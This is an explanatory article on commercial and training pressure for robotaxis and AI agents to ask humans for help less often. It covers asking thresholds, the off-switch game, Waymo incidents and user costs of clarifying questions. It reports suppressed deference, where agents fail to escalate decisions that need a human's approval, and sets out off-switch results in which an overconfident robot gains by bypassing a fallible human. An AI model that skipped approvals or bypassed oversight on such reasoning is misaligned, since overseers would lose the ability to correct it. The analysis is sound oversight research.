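# Commercial and training pressure for AI assistants to ask humans less often

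## What counts as asking for help, and when is it worth the cost?

Self-driving taxis and AI agents do most of their work without a person, but they consult one at certain points. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user, such as editing files, writing code, sending email or making purchases. A robotaxi sends a question to staff in an operations centre, who give remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation while the car continues to drive itself. A coding agent asks its user what a requirement means or whether it may delete a folder. Each such request is an escalation, and the escalation rate is the number of escalations per mile, per task or per conversation.

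Robotaxi companies, users of AI agents, common training methods and standard benchmarks all push AI systems to ask humans for help less often. The rate of asking may fall because a system has become more competent or because its deference has been suppressed. Deference means leaving a decision to a human who has needed information or the authority to decide. It is suppressed when a system fails to escalate a decision it should have escalated, because training, instructions or incentives discouraged it.

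A robotaxi's request for help can be a single yes-or-no question. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash.

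*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for one developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused until the developer replies.

### Questions and permissions

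The coding agents' requests are clarifying questions, which seek missing information about what the person wants, while the robotaxi's request sought information about the scene on the road. Greater competence should make both rarer. A better vision system recognises the bus, and a better coding agent, as Wang and colleagues point out, may find the intended behaviour in the project's tests or issue history. Some clarifying questions will remain however skilled the agent is, because it can't find an answer if the developer never decided, for example, whether the discounts combine.

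A system requests approval because the human has the authority to decide, however confident the system is. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short test scenarios for AI agents, uses two file examples to distinguish requests for approval from requests for information. An agent that asks which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means needs a fact, while an agent that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" needs permission, which it can need even when it has every fact. One way to sort a doubtful case is to consider whether the system would still have to ask if it were certain, and right, about everything relevant. If it would, the request is for approval.

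An agent should not send fewer approval requests just because it has become more competent. But the number can still fall for legitimate reasons. The agent can choose an action that needs no approval. In Pochampally's example, an instruction to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder reasonably covers moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but does not clearly cover erasing it. The person can also decide to give the agent more authority, which does not change the agent's competence.

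Software for building agents already treats permission requests and clarifying questions differently. In its developer documentation, Anthropic lists both as situations in which its Claude models request input. Claude might need permission to use a tool, for instance to delete files, or need to clarify something, for instance which database to use. A permission prompt appears when Claude attempts an action that no rule or setting has already allowed, whereas a clarifying question appears only if the model decides to call the question tool. Training therefore directly affects clarifying questions, while the number of permission prompts also depends on settings that the developer or user controls. For example, a user can approve an action and have matching actions skip the prompt from then on, which can sharply reduce the number of prompts without any change to the model.

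*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) divides the reasons for pausing more finely and recommends a response to each. In a specification gap, a required detail is missing. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why, the agent should name the missing fields and ask only for those. In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm the state of the world, for example because a web page never showed whether a form went through. The agent should run one limited check and hand off to a human only if the check fails. In an authority gap, the next step makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved, and the agent should state the consequences and request approval. A pause in which the agent checks something itself does not count as an escalation. A hand-off does, and it differs from a question because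 the human takes over the work, as when a Waymo roadside crew retrieves a stuck car.

Robotaxis also make both kinds of request. A report from Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators in February 2026, describes remote staff as giving approvals or clarifications in confusing road situations. The distinction is harder to draw on the road than in a file system. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones and asks which lane they close, which is clearly a request for information. In another of its examples, staff guide a car into a private driveway, where it would not ordinarily go, to let a truck pass. That looks more like permission to depart from a rule. "Confirmation" requests fall between the two, because they have the form of an approval request but usually serve to get a second reading of the scene. If the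 car's own reading became reliable enough, these requests could stop without reducing anyone's authority.

Agents' questions can also be hard to classify. Pochampally let eight models act with simulated tools and collected 227 episodes that ended in a question. In 120 of them, the question was a simple request for permission that a "yes" fully answered. The other 107 questions needed more than a "yes". Some proposed a different action, some asked when to act, and some sought both a missing fact and permission. People also disagree about where approval is needed. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and where the user had not asked for the proposed action, 52.8% of their votes still went to simply taking it. Any count of needed cases (cases in which the system should have escalated, given the information and authority it had at the time) therefore depends partly on judgment.

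### The asking rule

For requests that seek information, let q be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if the system takes a wrong action, and c the cost of asking. A system that acts alone has an expected loss of qL. If it asks, and the human catches every mistake, it incurs only the cost c. The system should therefore ask when qL exceeds c, or equivalently when q exceeds c/L. This ratio is the asking threshold, the estimated chance of error above which the system asks instead of acting. The gain from a correct action does not affect the comparison, because the system gets it either way.

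Suppose an action gains 10 if the user wants it and loses 30 if not, and asking first subtracts 2. If q is the probability that the user doesn't want the action, asking is worthwhile when q is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. At q = 0.20, acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Asking avoids the expected loss of 6 and is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, so the agent asks. But if the agent wrongly estimates q at 0.05, it expects a question to avoid a loss of only 1.5, which is less than 2. It therefore acts without asking and gets 4 less on average than if it had asked.

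| Chance the action is unwanted | Act | Ask | Leave it undone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 7.8 | 0 | Act |
| 5% | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |
| 6.7% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 | Act or ask |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | −10.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | −26.0 | −1.0 | 0 | Leave it undone |

An agent that overestimates q and asks needlessly loses at most 2 on any one action, but an agent that underestimates q can lose far more, averaging 13 if the true chance is 50%. However, needless questions can be much more frequent than harmful actions, and they are certain to annoy users, which is part of why designers face pressure mostly to make agents ask less often.

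The rule makes several assumptions, each of which fails in some cases. It assumes that the human answers correctly, which did not happen in Austin, and that the system's estimate of q is accurate. It treats c as one fixed number, whereas Wang and colleagues count separately the notification, the human's time in answering and the delay while the task waits. They also note that when several agents share one human, each question delays the other agents. The rule ignores the option of looking the answer up. It also assumes that a single party bears both L and c. A company that pays for every question but would bear only a third of the loss from a mistake faces a threshold of 2/10, or 20%. It would rationally let its system act alone in many cases where the people affected would want it to ask first.

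The idea is much older than current AI agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut used the text of a message to compute the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then compared the expected utility of doing nothing, asking the user, and opening the calendar to fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants to schedule something and another if not, so its expected utility is a straight line in p, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. Asking is better than an unwanted action but worse than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best option at intermediate values of p. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and the other between asking and acting.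 The worked example has the same structure. With p = 1 − q, the agent should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask between 20% and about 93%, and act above that.

Horvitz also showed how the thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted pop-up does more damage when the user is deep in another task, so LookOut should require more confidence before acting. A user in a hurry loses more from inaction, so LookOut should require less. LookOut also let users enter the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves, so the people who would be interrupted by its questions and harmed by its mistakes could decide how often it asked.

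Approval requests fit this framework badly. A designer could add a penalty for acting without permission to L, but the agent would then skip the request whenever it was confident enough or the human busy enough, even though neither gives it permission to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should specify which individual actions count as high-impact, rather than leaving the model to infer this from the wording of the request. Some evidence suggests that current models can work this way. Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to ask, and their average accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask ranged from 97.3% to 100%. However, the cases were synthetic and the rules explicit, whereas most real instructions don't mention permission.

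### Deference in the off-switch game

A second line of work starts from the worry that an AI system might prevent people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot, which wants to maximise U, has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

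How much is waiting worth to the robot? Without the human, its best option is worth the larger of E[U] (the expected value of acting) and 0. If it waits, a rational human lets the action through exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the robot would otherwise act because E[U] is positive, the human helps only by blocking the action when U is negative. Δ is then the probability that U is negative times the average loss when it is. This is qL in the notation of the asking rule, and in the worked example it is 0.2 × 30 = 6, the expected loss that a question avoids. If the robot would otherwise do nothing, the human helps by allowing the action when U is positive, and Δ is the probability that U is positive times the average gain when it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is the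 smaller of these two quantities. It is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

As the robot grows surer that the human wants the action, the probability that U is negative approaches zero, and so does Δ, which bears on escalation rates. The fall can be steep. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, Δ is about 0.083. If the standard deviation is halved, Δ is about 0.004, roughly a twentieth as much.

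In the original game this has no effect on behaviour, because waiting has no cost and any positive Δ is reason enough to defer. Once asking has a cost c, the robot defers only while Δ exceeds c, so at some level of certainty it stops deferring, even if it has no hostility to oversight. Stopping is correct if the robot has learned what the human wants, but it also stops if training has raised its confidence without raising its knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Their remedy is accurate uncertainty. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt made it more deferential but less useful.

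The robot in the game also defers only because it is uncertain about U. If it knew U for certain, it would gain nothing from a rational human's decision. This is a reasonable model of a clarifying question, but it gives no reason to request approval beyond the chance of being wrong. A designer who wants agents to ask permission even when they are sure needs another way to produce that behaviour.

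Matters get worse if the human errs. Suppose that in the worked example the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, approving some bad actions and blocking some good ones. At q = 0.20 the net benefit of asking falls from 4 to 2.6, and the threshold rises from 6.7% to about 10.7%. With a 30% error rate, asking at q = 0.20 does slightly more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

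Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U, π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices track the action's real value. The second is the value that would be lost if the overrulings were random. As the robot grows more certain, Δ shrinks towards zero from above if the human is perfect, but falls below zero if the human is fallible, and the robot then does better by bypassing the human. The paper's example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a car with a firm, mistaken belief about its own driving would also conclude that it should not offer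 one to a competent adult.

In the Austin case, the car was right to stop and its question was sensible, but the wrong answer led it to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car may use or reject what remote staff tell it, but a car that was unsure enough to ask has little basis for rejecting the answer. Judged by whether the car needed help, the escalation was correct despite its bad outcome. An escalation rate would count it the same as one that a human answered well.

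Even a perfectly rational human may be the wrong person to ask, if the agent can see something that the human cannot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. The agent knows which version its code suits, but only the human knows which version is running. The right code gains 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Old code (for 1.0) fails harmlessly on the new version and loses 1, while new code (for 2.0) crashes the computer on the old version and loses 5. If the agent always waits for approval, the human has to approve or refuse without knowing which code it is, and their best possible average is 1. If the agent runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, it asks half as often and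 the average rises to 1.75.

That example assumes the agent's request carries no information. If the agent could tell the human which version the code suits, the human could approve only the good cases and the average would be 2, better than either policy. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can leave the whole decision to the human. By this reasoning, a low-quality approval prompt is itself a reason to defer less.

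More recent models include the cost of asking. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent chooses between playing (going ahead) and asking, while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can intervene only if the agent has asked, a restriction meant to isolate what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private knowledge on both sides. The human knows her own preferences, and the AI knows how good its proposals are. This more closely resembles supervising a coding agent, where the human knows what the program is for but often cannot tell whether the code is good.

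### What moves an escalation rate

An escalation rate depends on how often hard cases arise, how well the system handles them, and where its asking threshold lies. Suppose an agent with the payoffs above does 1,000 tasks. Its chance of error is 1% on 900 of them and 20% on the other 100. With a threshold of 6.7%, it asks 100 times, a rate of 10%. That rate can halve for three different reasons. Users may bring 50 fewer hard tasks. The agent may improve, so that its true chance of error falls to 3% on 50 of the hard tasks. It then rightly acts alone on those and gains 140 in total. Or its estimate may fall to 3% on 50 hard tasks while the true chance stays at 20%, which has the same effect as raising the threshold on them. It then acts alone on those and loses 200. The improved agent and the overconfident one produce identical logs, which show 50 questions and an estimated 3% chance of error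 on the hard tasks the agent kept. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as audits of the unescalated tasks or curves of actual error against confidence.

All three influences were present in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for an answer. This caused no notable trouble in the early hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their normal volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though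 the company notes that ordinary traffic accounts for some of them. The filing mentions no change to the cars' software that afternoon. A normally rare hard case had become common, and as the queue of requests grew, each request disrupted traffic more because the waiting car was now blocking a street.

Waymo's response seems to have changed both how well its cars handle dark signals and how readily they ask for help. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that a car approaching a dark signal there has good reason to believe that the signal has lost power. This lowers the chance of error and makes a request less necessary. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also explains that the company set up its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and is now refining them to match its current scale. That reads like a change in the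 threshold for asking, which may be justified, since the asking rule calls for fewer questions when they become more burdensome. Because both changes reduce requests, a lower count after the next blackout would not show how much each had contributed. In *Fleet response*, Waymo mentions only competence, saying that the system resolves more ambiguous situations and needs less help as it improves.

The rate at which a model turns to the user can change even when the model and the cases stay the same. Pochampally tested ten models on the same 48 scenarios in two settings. In one, the model judged a proposed action and could answer that the user should approve it first. In the other, it carried out the task itself and could question the user at any time. Every model turned to the user less often when acting. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 47.5% of scenarios when judging and 4.2% when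 acting. Easier tasks or a more capable model cannot explain the drop, since neither changed. The models may have been less inclined to ask when acting, but the two settings differed in several respects, and a model choosing its own action may sometimes have picked a safer one that needed no permission.

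## Why do robotaxi companies want fewer requests for remote help?

Waymo's cars share a pool of remote staff, none of whom watches any particular car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and Waymo's system matches the request with an available remote assistant certified to handle that type. The assistant sends back information or advice and returns to the pool, typically within seconds. Some requests concern the cabin, such as whether it is empty or clean, and others ask for a path around an obstacle. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

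Many of these requests cause no delay. According to McNamara, a car may ask for more context even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves "a vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers. But a request to confirm that a traffic light is out can keep the car stopped until someone replies. Waymo's total includes both kinds of request, so it could fall sharply without reducing the number of cars stopped in the road.

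Some requests are for approval. May Mobility told Markey that its remote staff approve driving choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The company can reduce these requests by approving more behaviour in advance.

### What a request costs

Staff are the most obvious cost. Companies have to train people and keep enough of them on shift at all hours, whether or not any cars need help. Motional trains each recruit for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its staff every six months. The less often cars need help, the more cars one assistant can support. If a car spends a share r of its driving time in remote sessions, and an assistant can be busy for a share u of a shift, one assistant can support u/r cars. With r at 3% and u at 50%, that is about 17 cars. Halving r to 1.5% raises it to about 33.

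A company can't push u close to 100%, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose 20 assistants are certified for one type of request and each takes 30 seconds, so they clear 40 requests a minute. At 20 requests a minute, nearly every car gets an immediate answer. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after eight minutes a new request has 80 others ahead of it and waits two minutes. A company with a high request rate can pay for spare staff who are idle most of the time, or it can take cars off the road when staff are short and lose the fares. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre or "reduce robotaxi availability" if it needs to.

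A car that waits in a traffic lane also delays everyone behind it. The City and County of San Francisco's slide presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) notes that the robotaxi company Cruise did not disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted, while the city recorded stops lasting from minutes to hours. Companies worry about the public's reaction. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the Chinese operator Pony.ai, told investors in Pony AI's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that people will not accept a car that "simply stops dead on a high-speed road to wait for rescue". On the same call, the chief financial officer promised to lower operating costs further.

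A new California law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also requires companies to provide remote drivers and local support from 2028. An operator can avoid the fine by answering requests faster, having its cars wait out of the way, or having them ask for help less often.

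Some requests are worth keeping for commercial reasons alone. Motional told Markey that routes its staff have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data", so answering a request now may prevent a later one. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. If they did this less, Tesla would have to retrieve more cars in person, which is slower and probably more expensive.

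### Cruise's rate and Waymo's staffing

The most specific public figures on remote help are from 2023 and concern Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* collected them after the *New York Times* reported on the size of Cruise's support staff. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in complex urban environments. A spokesperson said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. The spokesperson also said that cars often started a session before it was certain that they needed help. These figures imply that assistants spent between 30% (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%) of their time in sessions.

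Vogt thought the rate was already low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and he valued having humans review certain situations. He had reason to make the rate sound unimportant, since Cruise had grounded its whole fleet about a month earlier after a violent collision. Still, his remark is evidence that a robotaxi company doesn't always see large savings in fewer requests.

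Waymo operates on a larger scale. As of 17 February 2026, it had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, about half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, compared with 15 to 20 at Cruise, though the ratio for vehicles in use is lower because some of Waymo's fleet is parked or charging at any moment.

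These figures don't reveal how often a car asks for help. The calculation that follows is the author's, not Waymo's. Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of a week provide 11,760 staff-hours, so each staff-hour supports about 340 miles of driving. To get from there to a rate, one would also need to know how long a session lasts and how much of the time assistants are busy, and Waymo has published neither in usable detail. Plausible guesses give very different answers:

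| Length of a session | Assistants busy half the time | Assistants busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | One session per 6 miles | One session per 11 miles |
| Two minutes | One session per 23 miles | One session per 45 miles |

One session per 6 miles would be only slightly better than Cruise's rate in 2023, while one per 45 miles would be about ten times better. The table counts only the requests that an assistant answered. If cars resolved nine in ten requests themselves, one answered session per 45 miles would mean one request every 4.5 miles. But some of the 70 assistants deal with collisions or check cabins, so sessions about driving are rarer than the table's figures.

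By the same figures, remote assistance would cost about 10 cents a mile if a staff-hour cost $34 (an assumed figure, and perhaps too high given the staff in the Philippines). Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride they give, so that comes to about a dollar a ride, and halving the request rate might save 50 cents. This fits Vogt's view that there is little to gain on any one trip, but the total grows with the fleet. At ten times the mileage and the same request rate, Waymo would need about 700 assistants on duty. The engineering work to eliminate one type of request costs roughly the same for 300 cars as for 30,000, so it becomes more worthwhile as a company expands.

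Waymo has expanded since February. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), it was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August 2026, and the cars were still meeting situations they weren't prepared for. Its staffing and rate of help requests have probably changed too, and new cities could have temporarily raised the rate.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

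On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US operators how often their vehicles request remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changes the vehicle's plan. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, all seven declined to give a rate.

Their explanations differed. McNamara called Waymo's rate a trade secret that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. May Mobility objected that its rate changes continually and that companies have no standard way of measuring it, so published numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. The trucking company Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla skipped the question, though it answered the ones before and after it, and made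 a general reference to trade secrets at the end of its letter. Zoox described how its system works but gave no rate.

May Mobility's objection has some merit. Waymo counts requests that its cars go on to resolve themselves, Cruise counted sessions that its cars opened as a precaution, and Tesla's remote staff also respond to requests from riders. A common definition would remove much of this inconsistency. Companies could, for instance, count only the times a car stood still waiting for an answer, or the times the answer changed what the car did, which Markey asked about in the second part of his question.

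The trade-secret argument is harder to assess from outside, but Waymo has been flexible about it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that a Waymo representative cited trade secrets on 9 January 2026, when California's regulator asked how many cars had stalled in the San Francisco power failure. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published a count of stops, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. No company appears to have published a request rate since Markey's inquiry.

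McNamara told Markey that improvements to Waymo's driving system had "materially reduced the rate of RA requests per mile over time" (RA stands for remote assistance), that Waymo expected the improvement to continue, and that "our staffing levels will change accordingly". He gave no figure or starting date. The claim is plausible, because Waymo has good reason to fix the problems that generate the most requests. But the rate would also fall if the cars drove easier miles or had a higher threshold for asking for help.

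A company that plans its staffing around a falling rate of help requests saves money if the forecast is right, but it has fewer people to respond if hard cases suddenly multiply.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, a change it attributed to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. This is good evidence that its cars now handle obstacles better relative to everything else, but it doesn't give the overall rate of requests. For example, if the cars once made 90 obstacle requests and 10 others per thousand miles, a 6% share could mean that obstacle requests fell to fewer than one while the others stayed at 10, which would cut the total by 89%. It could also mean that obstacle requests fell to 6 while the others rose to 94, which would leave the total unchanged.

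Political attention adds to the pressure. Markey's office argues that frequent help from remote staff undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. By that standard, every request counts against the company, even a sensible one. People have long interpreted California's disengagement reports, which count the times a human takes over from a test car, in much the same way. Proposed disclosure rules could lead people to judge remote assistance like this too, which would give companies a reason to lower the number of requests even where a request costs them almost nothing.

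### The San Francisco power failure

Requests for remote help themselves caused harm during the power failure of 20 December 2025, when some Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for confirmation from remote staff, who could not keep up. After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure.

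City staff had trouble reaching Waymo to have the cars moved. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that dispatchers called that line 31 times in all.

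Waymo logged 1,593 long stops that day under the California Public Utilities Commission's definition, which counts a stop only if the car "cannot proceed" without outside assistance. Only 829 Waymo vehicles spent any time in the affected area, an average of nearly two stops each, though both SFCTA and KQED took the figure to mean about 1,500 separate cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff, tow trucks or first responders had to move the car in the other 60 or so.

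Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and argues that nobody can be certain a car needed remote help to move again without an expert review of each stop. It also points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These are fair points, but Waymo has not published how many cars waited at dark signals for an answer, and for how long, which would be the best measure of the harm. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

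Outside experts criticised the company's management and the places where the cars stopped, rather than the number of requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" by the company, and apparently no software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focused on what a car does while it waits. He has argued for years that the industry's standard for a "minimal risk condition", the safe state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue, should set a minimum, and he thinks the stops in intersections and traffic lanes show why. Aurora says that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That would be harder at a crowded city junction, but it shows that the disruption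 a request causes depends partly on where the vehicle waits for the answer.

Waymo tried to respond better to requests for remote help and to reduce their number. It set up alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It also told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, though its representative could not say how many people it had added.

Within days of the power failure, Waymo also announced the blackout information for its cars, which reduces requests by letting them cross dark intersections "more decisively". Spare staff cost money every night, whereas a software update costs little to run once engineers have written it. After such an outage, a company will therefore tend to prefer an update that reduces requests over extra staff to answer them.

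Waymo may have been right to reduce its confirmation checks. It set them up when its fleet was small and a single waiting car was a minor nuisance. With hundreds of cars sharing one pool of assistants, each request also delays the others, so asking causes more delay than the designers first assumed. Waymo's filing does not compare how cars cross dark intersections with and without a confirmation, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the change was safe. Public scrutiny has continued. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reported that traffic jams on 4 July 2026 had added to the city's complaints.

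### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin school-bus case of 12 January 2026, the Waymo car received remote help, but the help was wrong. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified the federal road-safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

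A month later, the car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, as NTSB established from video. Four other vehicles then drove past the bus before the remote assistant answered that it was not a school bus with active signals. The Waymo car then passed the bus too, followed by the vehicle behind it. Five of the six vehicles that passed apparently had human drivers.

NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer, but the way Waymo organises the work may be relevant. Assistants don't follow a car before its request arrives, and Waymo measures their performance by handling time as well as correctness. Both practices keep sessions short and cheap, and both could make it easier to misread a scene. Markey's office has raised two other possible explanations, that the assistant had no US driver's licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Both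 seem weaker, because the assistant was in Michigan, not in the Philippines, and Waymo puts the median one-way delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, while the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past.

How the car uses the answer matters as much as the answer itself. Suppose its software had put the chance of an active school bus at 80%, and remote assistants are right 95% of the time (both numbers are invented). After a "No", the chance is still 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is far too high to drive past a bus that may be letting children on. A car that combined the answer with its own evidence would have stayed where it was and asked someone else.

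Waymo could respond to such a case by making fewer requests and relying more on the car's own perception. That would be sensible only if the car now recognises school buses more reliably than Waymo's remote assistants do. The record gives reason for caution, because NTSB's account mentions remote staff only in the 12 January case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the agency was soon looking into a further pass, in Austin on 25 March. Waymo could instead require a second assistant's opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would roughly double the staff cost of those requests and hold the car a few seconds longer, though the law requires it to wait anyway if the bus is loading.

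## Why do users and sellers of AI agents want fewer questions?

An AI agent's questions go to its user, who is often in the middle of something else, whereas a robotaxi's questions go to the company's own paid staff. Typing a reply may take ten seconds, but getting back into the earlier task takes longer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. *EditFlow* (2026) cites an average of about 23 minutes. At 10 minutes each, a developer would lose half an hour to three quick questions during an afternoon of bug-fixing. These figures are for interruptions in general, and a developer who is just waiting for the agent would lose much less.

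The delay caused by a question can be a bigger problem for users than the interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can't start a large task and walk away under the default permission prompts. Suppose a developer starts an eight-hour job at 6 pm, and the agent stops at 6:20 to ask which of two date formats to use. At 9 the next morning, the developer finds 20 minutes of work done. A wrong guess might have taken an hour to correct, so this developer would reasonably prefer an agent that guesses, at least where the guess is easy to undo.

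An agent that continues on a wrong assumption without asking also creates work for the developer later, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Much of that pushback probably had nothing to do with a missing question, but users notice the questions an agent asks more easily than the ones it should have asked.

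### How people rate clarifying questions

People often like good clarifying questions. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a system that helped people find a product by asking a series of questions. Users answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66 to 84% found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Even willing users were not always reliable, since 12 to 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for.

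Evidence from web search is similar. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used a search engine's clarifying options than across the search engine as a whole. People chose whether to use the options, so the difference may partly reflect who used them. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous queries benefit most.

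A more recent experiment found that questions raised satisfaction but made people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers. The others got a recommendation straight away. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves.

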